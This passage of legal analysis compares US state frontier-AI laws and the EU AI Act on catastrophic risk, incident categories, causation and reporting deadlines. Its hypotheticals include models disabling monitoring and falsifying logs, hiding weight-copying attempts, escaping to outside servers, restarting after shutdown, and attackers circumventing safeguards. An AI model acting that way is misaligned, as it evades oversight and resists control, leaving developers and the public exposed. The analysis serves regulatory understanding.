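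The July draft covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the enacted text covers an attack only if no human meaningfully supervises it. A hacker who has a model write malware and then directs the attack himself therefore falls outside the definition, even if he causes several billion dollars in damage. The definition also excludes accidents in which the model neither commits a listed crime, such as murder, nor escapes control. If a model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and 60 workers died, the definition would probably not cover their deaths.

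SB 53 has no counterpart to New York's rule on intervening humans, but this list partly serves the same purpose. If a terrorist uses a model's expert help to build a biological weapon, the terrorist's own choices don't take the case outside the definition, whereas a criminal's supervision of a model during a cyberattack or theft probably does.

### What the exclusions remove

A risk that meets all of these criteria is still not a catastrophic risk if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, publicly accessible information, or harm from a model combined with other software.

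The exclusion for public information applies when a model's output is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model. The later amendments added this exclusion, which was not in the July draft. It follows from the idea of marginal risk, since a model adds little risk if a library book contains the same instructions.

Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on the meaning of "substantially similar form". Suppose a model reads forty published papers, works out which are wrong and turns the rest into a single working procedure. The exclusion probably wouldn't apply, because the procedure itself was not public even though every fact in it was. The committee drew a similar contrast between a search engine, which points to sources about dangerous pathogens, and a model that can combine those sources and guide a user through making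 such a pathogen.

A developer also cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the other source must not be a foundation model. The exclusion covers only information. It does not apply if a model uses a publicly documented software flaw to break into a power company by itself, because the danger then comes from what the model did.

SB 1047's version covered information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Under that wording, a developer would have had trouble relying on a formula in an obscure technical archive. SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person, so if a chatbot gives the formula to an attacker who would never have found the archive, the developer can still argue that the information was public.

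SB 1047 contains an early use of "materially contribute", in an exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software. Such harm didn't count if the model "did not materially contribute" to what the other software could do. SB 53 uses the phrase in the same exclusion and also as the main causal test.

That makes the exclusion partly redundant, but it still clarifies how to treat AI agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser. When the model chooses the targets and plans the attack, its contribution is plainly material.

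### How large a contribution must be

None of the three states defines "materially contribute", and the committee's two analyses repeat the phrase without explaining it. The closest familiar concept in California law is the substantial factor, which judges explain to juries in injury cases using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). A factor is substantial if a reasonable person would see its contribution to the harm as more than "remote or trivial", and an optional sentence adds the but-for test. The instruction doesn't govern SB 53, but it helps to separate the possible readings of "materially contribute".

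Suppose five trained chemists are planning a gas attack and get stuck. A frontier model gives them expert advice that is not publicly available, and they finish the weapon. They would probably have solved the problem themselves in another month. The attack seriously injures 60 people.

If a material contribution is anything more than a trivial one, the model's advice qualifies, and the developer has to report.

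The answer is less clear if the optional but-for sentence also applies. The developer could describe the harm as a gas attack by this group, which would have happened anyway. A regulator could describe it as the injury of these 60 people, who might not have been in the building a month later. The European Commission's draft guidance deals with this problem by considering the harm "in its concrete form". The state laws have no such phrase.

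If "material" means "important", the threshold is higher. SB 53 uses the word this way elsewhere, as when it forbids "materially false or misleading" statements, presumably meaning ones false or misleading enough to matter. Saving five experts one month might then be too little to count as a material contribution.

A developer could go further and argue that contribution should be measured by how much harder the attack would have been without the model. An early version of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, took this approach, covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". But the legislature dropped those words before the veto, and SB 53 deals with marginal risk partly through the exclusion for public information. That exclusion would be largely redundant if "materially contribute" already required a comparison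 with what attackers could find elsewhere.

"More than trivial" seems the best reading for a reporting law, because "contribute" is weaker than "enable" and the thresholds and the list of model conduct already exclude minor events. A developer could object that New York's legislators wrote "substantial factor" when they wanted a similar standard, so different words should mean something different. That argument would be stronger if the same legislature had chosen both phrases for the same law.

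California has no obvious process for settling the question soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. A court would probably consider what "materially contribute" means only if the attorney general sued a developer over a missing report or some other violation.

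### The four critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, and a catastrophic risk is not itself one of them. The final amendments changed three of the four. The committee's September analysis describes the change as limiting certain categories "to those that actually result in harm".

| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft | No harm needed | Only if it "results in" a death or physical injury |
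| Harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Reportable | Same words |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if "causing death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm needed | No harm needed, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

These amendments fit poorly with the committee's account of why the state wants reports. Its September analysis repeats a sentence from July describing a system that catches potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The analysis also gives the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped develop a bioweapon, which would call for immediate notice to law enforcement. If nobody has released the weapon and nobody is hurt, that incident doesn't clearly fit any of the four enacted categories.

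A single injury, serious or not, makes a case of stolen weights or loss of control reportable. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control and caused one worker to break a wrist, but not one that escaped and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone. The July draft would have covered the property damage.

The words "results in" and "causing" appear without "materially" or "foreseeable". US courts usually read such words as requiring at least a but-for cause. So the injury doesn't have to be one the developer could have predicted, but a contribution that made no difference to it probably wouldn't be enough.

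With stolen weights, the injury may come long after the theft. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Suppose thieves do this and sell copies. A year later, a buyer uses one to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft is a but-for cause of the death, but the death also depended on later choices by the thieves and the buyer, and SB 53 has no rule on whether those choices break the chain of causation. The developer would also have to discover that the hospital's attacker had used its model. Under the July draft, it would have reported the theft a year earlier.

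The category for catastrophic risks that materialise is hard to apply when an attack that could have killed thousands injures twelve people. The definition concerns a risk of harming more than 50 people, so the natural reading is that the risk has not materialised. A regulator could argue that it has, because the danger was catastrophic and some of the harm occurred, but this stretches the wording.

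Deception is the only category that requires no harm. For example, if a model repairing its developer's software switches off a monitoring tool and writes a false log entry to hide this, the event could be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The model must deceive its developer, so a lie to a customer doesn't count. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. An ordinary test of coding ability isn't such an evaluation, so deception during one could still count.

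The deception must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". "Demonstrates" refers to evidence rather than causation, so the event has to show that a catastrophe is more likely than people had reason to think. New York's 2025 Act had a similar requirement for safety incidents, but any increase in risk was enough. California requires a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution, and doesn't define "material". A model that hid repeated attempts to copy its own weights would probably qualify, but one that falsely reported finishing a routine task probably wouldn't.

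### New York and Illinois adopt California's text

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the entire original article.

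The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They include California's definition of catastrophic risk, its exclusions and its four critical safety incidents. New York dropped the rule on intervening humans, the threshold of 100 people and the requirement to report events that merely increased the risk of critical harm. The new article also has no ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum penalties fell to a tenth of their original level.

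In the case of the man who obtained a nerve agent by posing as a student, the developer can no longer avoid reporting by showing that no reasonable filter would have stopped him. The test is now whether the risk was foreseeable and material and whether the model's release materially contributed to the injuries. But New York will no longer require a report of stolen model weights until someone is hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on extreme risks, had praised the original Act for requiring a report before anyone was hurt. She told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities".

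New York's legislature removed "substantial factor" when it replaced the entire article to match California's law, so the removal is poor evidence that the legislature wanted a looser or stricter causal test.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition, exclusions and four incidents, and mainly adds a requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical".

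Some older summaries still give New York's repealed test. A table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists "100+ deaths" for New York and "50+ deaths" for California. The New York figure reflected the Act as of December 2025, but a developer relying on it in 2027 might wrongly conclude that an attack with 70 victims was reportable only in California. The table also omits serious injuries, which count towards the threshold in both states.

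The three states now use the same text, but their courts could interpret it differently. New York's new article includes rulemaking authority and requires the office that will receive the reports to recommend any needed updates to the law each year from 2028, according to the New York State Senate. The first official explanation of "materially contribute" could therefore come from New York, even though California wrote the definition.

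## 2026: the same harms put through both standards

The wording of two laws shows only roughly how often they would lead to different results for an actual event, so this section applies both standards to eight invented cases. Unless noted otherwise, each case involves a large American developer whose model exceeds the states' computing threshold and counts in the EU as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

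The state laws can still cover the harm even though it happens in an EU country. The New York State Senate's text limits that state's law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but doesn't limit where the harm occurs. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) don't mention location.

The cases also assume that every duty is already in force. In December 2026, only California's law and the EU duty on general-purpose models are in force. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and New York's new definitions take effect the same day.

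Each case goes through five steps in order, and the first one it fails decides the result:

1. Does the law cover the company?
2. Does it list this kind of harm?
3. Is the harm large enough?
4. Does the law list what the AI did?
5. Is the causal link close enough?

The AI Act does not list types of conduct, so the fourth step in the EU is to determine whether an incident or malfunction occurred. Under the state laws, most of these cases could qualify only as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The escaped model is an exception because loss of control is a separate category with no size threshold.

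| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Report | No report: too small |
| 2a. An attacker releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, causing 60 casualties | Report (unsettled) | Report |
| 2b. The same attack causes 40 casualties | Report (unsettled) | No report: too small (unsettled) |
| 3. An unsupervised agent's cyberattack costs $1.2 billion | Report (unsettled) | Report (unsettled) |
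| 4. A criminal directs every step of the same cyberattack | Report (unsettled) | No report: conduct not on the list (unsettled) |
| 5. An AI error disrupts a power grid seriously and irreversibly, with no deaths and $200 million in losses | Report by the model's provider; unsettled for a software supplier | No report: too small |
| 6. A recruitment system discriminates against thousands of people | Report (start date unsettled) | No report: company not covered |
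| 7. A model escapes control and one person is injured | Report if the injury is serious | Report |
| 8. The pathogen attack causes 60 casualties, but the model's help was already public in similar form | Unsettled: depends on the link | No report: exclusion from the listed conduct (unsettled) |

"Unsettled" marks a result that depends on a reading no court or final guidance has confirmed. The EU results for general-purpose models also assume that the four harms in Article 3(49) apply to models, although the article mentions only systems.

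### A death after medical advice

In the EU, the duty to report falls on the provider of the chatbot's model. A single death counts as a listed harm, and a dangerously wrong answer fits the Commission's examples of an incident. The provider has to report if the person probably wouldn't have taken the medicines without the answer.

Terms of use that tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice probably wouldn't help the provider much if regulators apply the approach in the European Commission's draft guidance to general-purpose models. The guidance also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people often ignore such warnings.

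Under the state laws, a single death is too few to report. If the same wrong answer killed more people, the type of conduct would still be an obstacle. Suppose 60 people died over a month after taking the same combination of medicines. The developer would first argue that these were 60 separate incidents, while the state laws require the deaths to come from a single incident. Even if it lost that argument, bad medical advice is not on the laws' list of conduct. The nearest entry is unsupervised conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it. A person who gave careless medical advice might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list.

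### The pathogen attack

With 60 casualties, the attack passes all five steps under the state laws if "casualties" means people killed or seriously injured. The developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because the statutes name help with biological weapons.

Forty casualties are too few to meet the threshold, even though the model did the same thing. The threshold is especially awkward for a disease, because people keep falling ill. If 40 people are seriously ill after one week and 51 after three, the duty to report presumably begins with the fifty-first patient, even if the developer has learned nothing new about its model. A regulator could still argue that the catastrophic risk had come true at 40, but that stretches the wording.

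The number of casualties makes no difference in the EU, but it is uncertain whether the law covers deliberate harm. According to act legal, the Code of Practice requires a provider's root cause analysis to cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". People usually circumvent safeguards on purpose, so the Code's drafters evidently expected some reports to concern deliberate misuse.

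The provider could also argue that no incident occurred. This defence fails if the model had safeguards against weapons questions and the attacker got round them, because the model then behaved unexpectedly. If the provider had released the model without such safeguards, it could argue that the model performed as designed. The AI Office has good reason to reject that argument, because it would give the least careful developer the best excuse for not reporting.

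### A cyberattack with and without a human in charge

The states' list of conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and an agent that plans and carries out the attack clearly contributes to the harm. The size threshold is harder to meet. It requires more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", which is narrower than the total cost of an attack. Stolen money and wrecked servers should count, and deleted data probably does too because the laws include intangible property. Lost sales and engineers' overtime are harder to describe as lost property. If they make up $300 million of the $1.2 billion, only $900 million remains, and the developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

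The developer might also dispute whether the attack was a single incident. If the agent broke into 400 companies over a weekend through the same software flaw, one campaign caused all the damage, but each company suffered its own break-in.

In the EU, the main question is whether the loss counts as serious harm to property. Destroyed equipment should count, but stolen money may not. A developer that has signed the Code would find it harder to argue against reporting, because act legal includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories report.

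When a criminal directs every step of an attack, the damage and the model's technical work are the same, but the case doesn't meet the state laws' conduct requirement because a human supervised the model. A developer could see in its own logs that the model wrote all the attack code and still have no duty to report under those laws.

Real attacks may well fall between these two versions. Suppose a criminal chooses the target, leaves the agent running for nine hours and approves only the final command. It is unclear whether this counts as "meaningful human oversight", which the US law firm Akerman lists among the ambiguous terms in Illinois's definition, along with "single incident" and "materially contribute". Akerman also asks whether the murder clause applies only when an AI kills people autonomously or also when it helps a human kill them. The narrower reading fits the text better, since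 the words about missing oversight apply to all the listed crimes.

Another entry on the list, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", describes an action by the model, but here the criminal evaded the safeguards and the model followed his instructions. A regulator might still argue that the model was no longer under its developer's control once he had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards.

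The EU text has no rule about supervision. The attack directed by a criminal raises the same question about deliberate misuse as the pathogen attack. The provider could also argue that an experienced criminal would have done the same damage with ordinary tools.

### The power grid

Suppose the grid operator uses an agent built on the developer's model, and the agent gives a wrong switching instruction that destroys several large transformers, which will take years to replace. This harm closely matches the EU's infrastructure category, and the Code includes it, so the model's provider should report it to the AI Office.

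The grid software supplier's duty to report is less clear, even if its product is a high-risk system. The Commission's draft treats EU laws on cybersecurity and essential services as equivalent reporting rules for electricity supply. On that reading, Article 73 would require the supplier to report only infringements of fundamental rights, not the destroyed transformers.

A decent argument against this reading is that Article 73 refers to *providers* that are subject to the other laws, and those laws mainly bind companies that run essential services, which a software supplier may not be. The draft is also hard to follow on this point. It calls for an initial report when providers don't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible, but then exempts most infrastructure disruptions from the duty to report. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents*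 (2025) expects that grid operators may have to notify authorities under the AI Act and both other regimes.

The case doesn't meet the state standard because $200 million is far below the threshold and nobody was hurt. Whether anyone can repair the grid doesn't matter. Even if the losses reached $2 billion, the case wouldn't qualify, because the list of conduct doesn't include a mistake by an agent under an engineer's supervision.

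### The recruitment system

The company here is a small firm that sells software for screening job applicants and has never trained a frontier model. The state laws don't cover it, so it doesn't have to report the harm under them. A frontier developer selling the same software wouldn't have to either, because the only harms those laws list are death, serious injury and damage to or loss of property.

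In the EU, the case matches one of the Commission's examples of a reportable infringement, and thousands of people should be enough to count as "large scale".

The duty's start date is less certain than the official timetable suggests. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading its original start date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, included incident reporting among the high-risk rules when it described the planned delay. The later date makes more sense, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and until they apply it is hard to say which providers would have to report.

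### The escaped model

Suppose an agent running warehouse software copies itself to a server its developer can't reach, then sends a command that makes a robot arm hit a worker. The state laws require a report of any loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and a bruise probably counts as bodily injury.

The EU standard counts harm to health only if it is serious. A bruise wouldn't qualify, but a broken wrist should, because the Commission's list includes temporary impairment of a body structure. The provider might still have to report under the Code, which treats copying a model's weights to an outside server as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anybody is hurt.

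None of the state laws defines "loss of control". An agent that copies itself to another server has clearly escaped, but one that keeps working for ten seconds after its user presses "stop" might be doing so only because the connection is slow.

### Help that was already public

In the last case, the attacker injures 60 people using a procedure that the model explained and an old textbook also contains. The state laws exclude public information, so they don't require the developer to report the harm. The result could change if the model did more than repeat the textbook, such as spending three weeks working out why the attacker's cultures kept dying, because the textbook probably didn't offer similar help.

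The AI Act has no such exclusion, but the availability of the textbook still matters to the causal link. If the attacker owned a copy and would have followed it the same day, the model made no difference. If he didn't know the book existed and couldn't have understood it, the attack probably wouldn't have happened without the model.

So what the attacker would otherwise have done determines the outcome under the EU's but-for test but is irrelevant to the state exclusion. The EU provider could also argue that answering a question from a textbook is normal performance and therefore not an incident.

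### The same harm with a weaker link

In most of these cases, the AI plays a large part in the harm. To see what the causal words do, we can keep the harm fixed and reduce the AI's part from one version to the next. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a group of hospitals and seriously harms 60 patients. In every version but the last, an agent acts without supervision. In the last, the attackers use the model only as an ordinary writing tool.

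| The AI's part | EU draft test | State test |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause: the agent finds an unknown flaw and does everything else itself | Close enough | Close enough |
| One of several necessary causes: the attack succeeds only because a hospital also skipped an update and its backups failed | Close enough | Close enough |
| Minor help: other software does the damage, but the agent guesses a password and saves the attackers a day | Unsettled | Unsettled |
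| Background use: the attackers use the model to correct the spelling in their ransom note after the attack | Not close enough | Not close enough |

Calling the AI the "sole cause" is a slight exaggeration, since people built the hospitals' network and started the agent, but neither law requires the AI to be the only cause. In the second version, the skipped update doesn't help the developer, because the attack also needed the agent.

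When the help is minor, EU and state law are uncertain for different reasons. In the EU, the provider may have to report if a one-day delay would have meant different patients on the wards, but the argument for reporting is much weaker if the patients would have been the same. In the states, the answer depends on how a court reads "materially", since one day's head start is more than trivial but perhaps not important.

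The two tests can also lead to opposite results. Suppose agents from two developers attack the hospitals on the same night, and either attack alone would have shut down the network in the same way. Under a strict but-for test in the EU, neither provider would have to report, whereas under the state laws both developers probably would. A court in either jurisdiction might well avoid the strict result, but the state wording makes that easier.

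It is harder to construct a case in which the EU's causal words cover more, because the AI's part would have to be necessary but immaterial. If a biological attack would have failed without a model's expert help, few people would call that help immaterial, however short the answer was.

### How much the causal words explain

Swapping the causal words is another way to test them. If the state laws used "directly or indirectly leads to" instead of "materially contribute", none of the nine state results in the first table would change. For example, the medical case would still involve only one death, and the criminal would still be supervising the cyberattack. If the AI Act used "materially contribute", its results would stay much the same, although the provider in the textbook case would find it harder to rely on what the attacker could have done without the model.

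Changing the other parts of the state laws has a larger effect. Removing the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion makes the pathogen attack with 40 casualties reportable. Removing the list of conduct instead makes the criminal-directed cyberattack reportable. Removing both also adds the medical death and the power grid case, which each fail both steps. The discriminatory recruitment system would still not be reportable, because the laws cover neither the company nor the harm, and the textbook case would still be excluded because it involves public information.

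The causal wording therefore explains almost none of the gap in these cases, partly because most of the cases chosen give the AI a large role. The wording will matter more when the AI's role is less clear, and probably most in Europe. One death is enough to meet the EU's harm threshold, and chatbot users die every day for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the causal test has to separate the relevant deaths from the rest. In the states, a developer considers causation only after the model has done something on a short list and more than 50 people have been seriously hurt or over $1 billion in property has been lost. The model's contribution will often be obvious by then.

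Lawyers don't always distinguish the two phrases. Freshfields writes that under the Commission's draft, an AI output can trigger reporting if it "contributes to the harm via a human decision". That is close to the states' "materially contribute", but the draft itself uses a but-for test.

### Where the state laws reach further

The EU text covers more of the eight cases, but the state laws cover some events that it leaves out. The clearest example is deception. If a model hides its actions from its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the state laws require the developer to report it even if nobody has been hurt. The EU's Article 3(49) requires harm. The Code calls for data on near misses, but according to act legal that data belongs in the report on a serious incident, so a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report.

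The state laws also cover minor injuries that result from a model's escape or from the theft of its weights. A sprained ankle would have to be reported in California but would probably not count as serious harm to health in the EU. But a signatory to the Code would already have had to report the theft itself.

The state definitions expressly include intangible property, so an unsupervised agent that stole $2 billion from bank accounts in a single incident would meet the threshold. The state laws would therefore give a regulator a firmer basis than the EU text for demanding a report of the theft, even though their threshold excludes nearly every other theft.

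Finally, the state laws don't require anything to go wrong with the model. If a developer deliberately released a model without safeguards against weapons questions and someone used it to help carry out an attack, the developer could argue in the EU that no incident had occurred. Under the state laws, the release itself could count as the contribution.

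## 2026: when a company must report, and how sure it must be

The cases so far assumed that the company already knew what its AI had done. Usually it finds out in stages. For example, it might hear of a death, then an engineer might notice something odd in a log, and weeks later an expert might confirm the cause. Each law must therefore specify how sure the company must be before it reports, separately from how closely the AI must be connected to the harm.

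### What starts each clock

For high-risk systems, the text of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets two time limits. The provider must report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that finds a likely link on the second day therefore can't wait until the fifteenth to report.

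A provider has at most two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and at most ten days to report a death. It must also report a death with less certainty, "as soon as it suspects" a causal relationship.

The outer limit runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. Article 73 doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness counts. Suppose an ambulance service realises on Monday that its call-ranking software led to a death, but doesn't tell the software company until Friday. If Monday counts, the company has lost four of its ten days before hearing anything.

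It is also unclear what the provider has to be aware of. A death is a serious incident only if the AI system led to it, so a provider could argue that merely hearing about the death doesn't start the reporting period. The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for when the company detected the incident and when it became aware that the incident was reportable, so the Commission evidently expects those dates to differ.

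For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds deadlines in days, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must also have established a causal link or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is one.

Involvement is much easier to establish than causation. A company can learn from chat logs within an hour that someone who died had asked about two medicines, but the logs may not show whether the answer made any difference. If the company learns of the conversation on the first day but has no reason to suspect a causal link until the twelfth, the ten-day limit for deaths has already passed, and the company presumably has to report at once.

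If a reporting deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company could benefit from not looking for incidents. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must also give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report incidents.

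For companies that haven't signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay." Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but they could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49), because under the Code's glossary the AI Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. However, a separate deadline for breaches would then have little purpose.

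California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law doesn't specify how sure they must be for an incident to count as discovered.

New York is more precise. The New York State Senate's text gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred, or after it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The 72 hours presumably run from whichever comes first, since otherwise a developer could delay its report by never making a formal determination. Because the second trigger depends on what the facts support, a developer can't avoid it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

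All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and a model's escape usually becomes one only when it injures or kills somebody. If an escaped model were about to open a dam's floodgates, the rule might not require the developer to call the police until the water had hurt someone.

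### What the report contains and who receives it

| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Certainty | Reasonable likelihood of a link; suspicion for a death | Suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief |
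| Recipient | National authority or AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Initial report, which may be incomplete, then a complete one | Seven items at first; causes and patterns later | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same four items as California |
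| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Maximum fine | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

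Illinois sets the same maximum fines as New York, but it requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The Code asks for much more information than the states do. act legal lists the seven items in the initial report:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and its victims
- the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to it
- the model involved
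- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- what the company recommends that the authorities do

The company later adds a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

The state reports are shorter, but one of their four required items, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, could be hard to write. For harm from a catastrophic risk, the developer must explain why the risk was foreseeable and how the model materially contributed to the harm, and in New York it must do so within 72 hours. An EU provider can describe the chain of events and leave more of the analysis for later.

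According to Herbosch and Bastians, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The Office also receives reports on high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A new paragraph added by the Omnibus requires the Office to pass this information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. It doesn't mention the authority of the country where the harm occurred. If a Dublin company's system led to a death in Lisbon, the report would go to Ireland's authority.

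In New York, members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It may share a developer's report with other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish anonymised information about incidents every year. It can also let developers meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if they send the state a copy of each report.

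The EU's fines could be far larger than those of US states. The AI Act's standard fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But Article 73 is not on the list of provisions that carry this fine, so member states set the penalty when a provider under national supervision fails to report. The Omnibus lets the AI Office impose the standard fine on companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, "including those not listed". Orrick notes that the office can also recover its costs when it finds a violation.

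### Whether the Omnibus postponed Article 73

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027.

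Article 73's reporting duty appears to bind nobody until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. It also amended Article 111, which covers high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules apply, including all those now on sale. The whole Act applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly on or after the date those rules begin to apply.

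The same rule creates a lasting exemption. If a company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, the company may never have to report the tool's failures under Article 73. The exemption also covers copies sold later, because it depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

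### A death on day 0

To compare the deadlines, suppose all these duties are in force and an American developer sells a European city an agent that ranks emergency calls. The agent runs on the developer's own frontier model.

On day 0, the dispatchers notice strange rankings and switch the agent off. An hour later, a man with a heart attack waits forty minutes for an ambulance and dies. The developer hears about the death that evening but assumes staff were ranking the calls by hand. On day 3, one of its engineers finds log entries suggesting that the agent had restarted itself and moved the man's call down the queue. On day 20, investigators confirm this and establish that an ambulance had been free.

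An agent restarting itself after its operators switch it off is plausibly a loss of control, so one death is enough to require a report under the state laws as well.

| Rule | Latest report if the log is enough | Latest report if only confirmation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Day 3 | Does not apply: suspicion is enough |
| Code of Practice | Day 13 | Does not apply if the suspicion was reasonable |
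| California | Day 18 | Day 35 |
| New York | Day 6 | Day 23 |

Under Article 73, the developer must report on day 3 because it now suspects a link. The ten-day limit matters only if the developer ignores the log. The Code allows ten days from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, but Article 55 forbids undue delay within that time.

California's reporting deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident. A developer could argue that it discovered only a possible incident on day 3, and that New York's legislature wrote "reasonable belief" because it wanted an earlier trigger. But New York's text was written after California's, so it is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant. The stated purpose of California's law is to let the government respond to emerging dangers, which supports a deadline of day 18.

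New York has the shortest deadline, but it can start running later than the EU's. If the log has four innocent explanations and one alarming one, the developer may suspect the agent without having grounds for a reasonable belief. The developer would then report to the EU on day 3 and to New York on day 23.

The emergency rule could require the developer to act sooner. If the log shows that the agent is still reordering calls, the next caller is in danger, and the developer should warn the city's emergency services by day 4. The developer could hardly argue that it needed until day 20 to discover the danger.

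The state test for loss of control is whether it caused the death. The contribution test applies to catastrophic risks, and it can delay a report further. Suppose a gas attack seriously injures 60 people on day 0. On day 3, the developer finds that the suspect had asked its chatbot about nerve agents. On day 20, the police tell the developer that the suspect's notes show he had been stuck until he followed the chatbot's advice.

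In the EU, the conversation may be enough for a reasonable suspicion on day 3, in which case a signatory to the Code would have to report by day 18, or by day 13 if anyone had died. In New York, the developer needs grounds to believe that the model gave expert-level help and that the help contributed materially. The conversation can show what the model told him, but not whether he used the advice or had already got it from a colleague, so the 72 hours might not start until day 20.

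When they begin also depends on what "materially" means. If any non-trivial contribution counts, detailed advice followed by an attack of the same kind could support a reasonable belief on day 3. If the contribution must be important, the developer can more plausibly wait for the notes.

The EU report comes earlier because the provider can file it on a suspicion, not because the EU's causal test is easier to satisfy. The but-for test in the Commission's draft guidance also depends on what the attacker would have done without the model, which the police notes would help to establish.

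### Whether regulators would get too many weak reports

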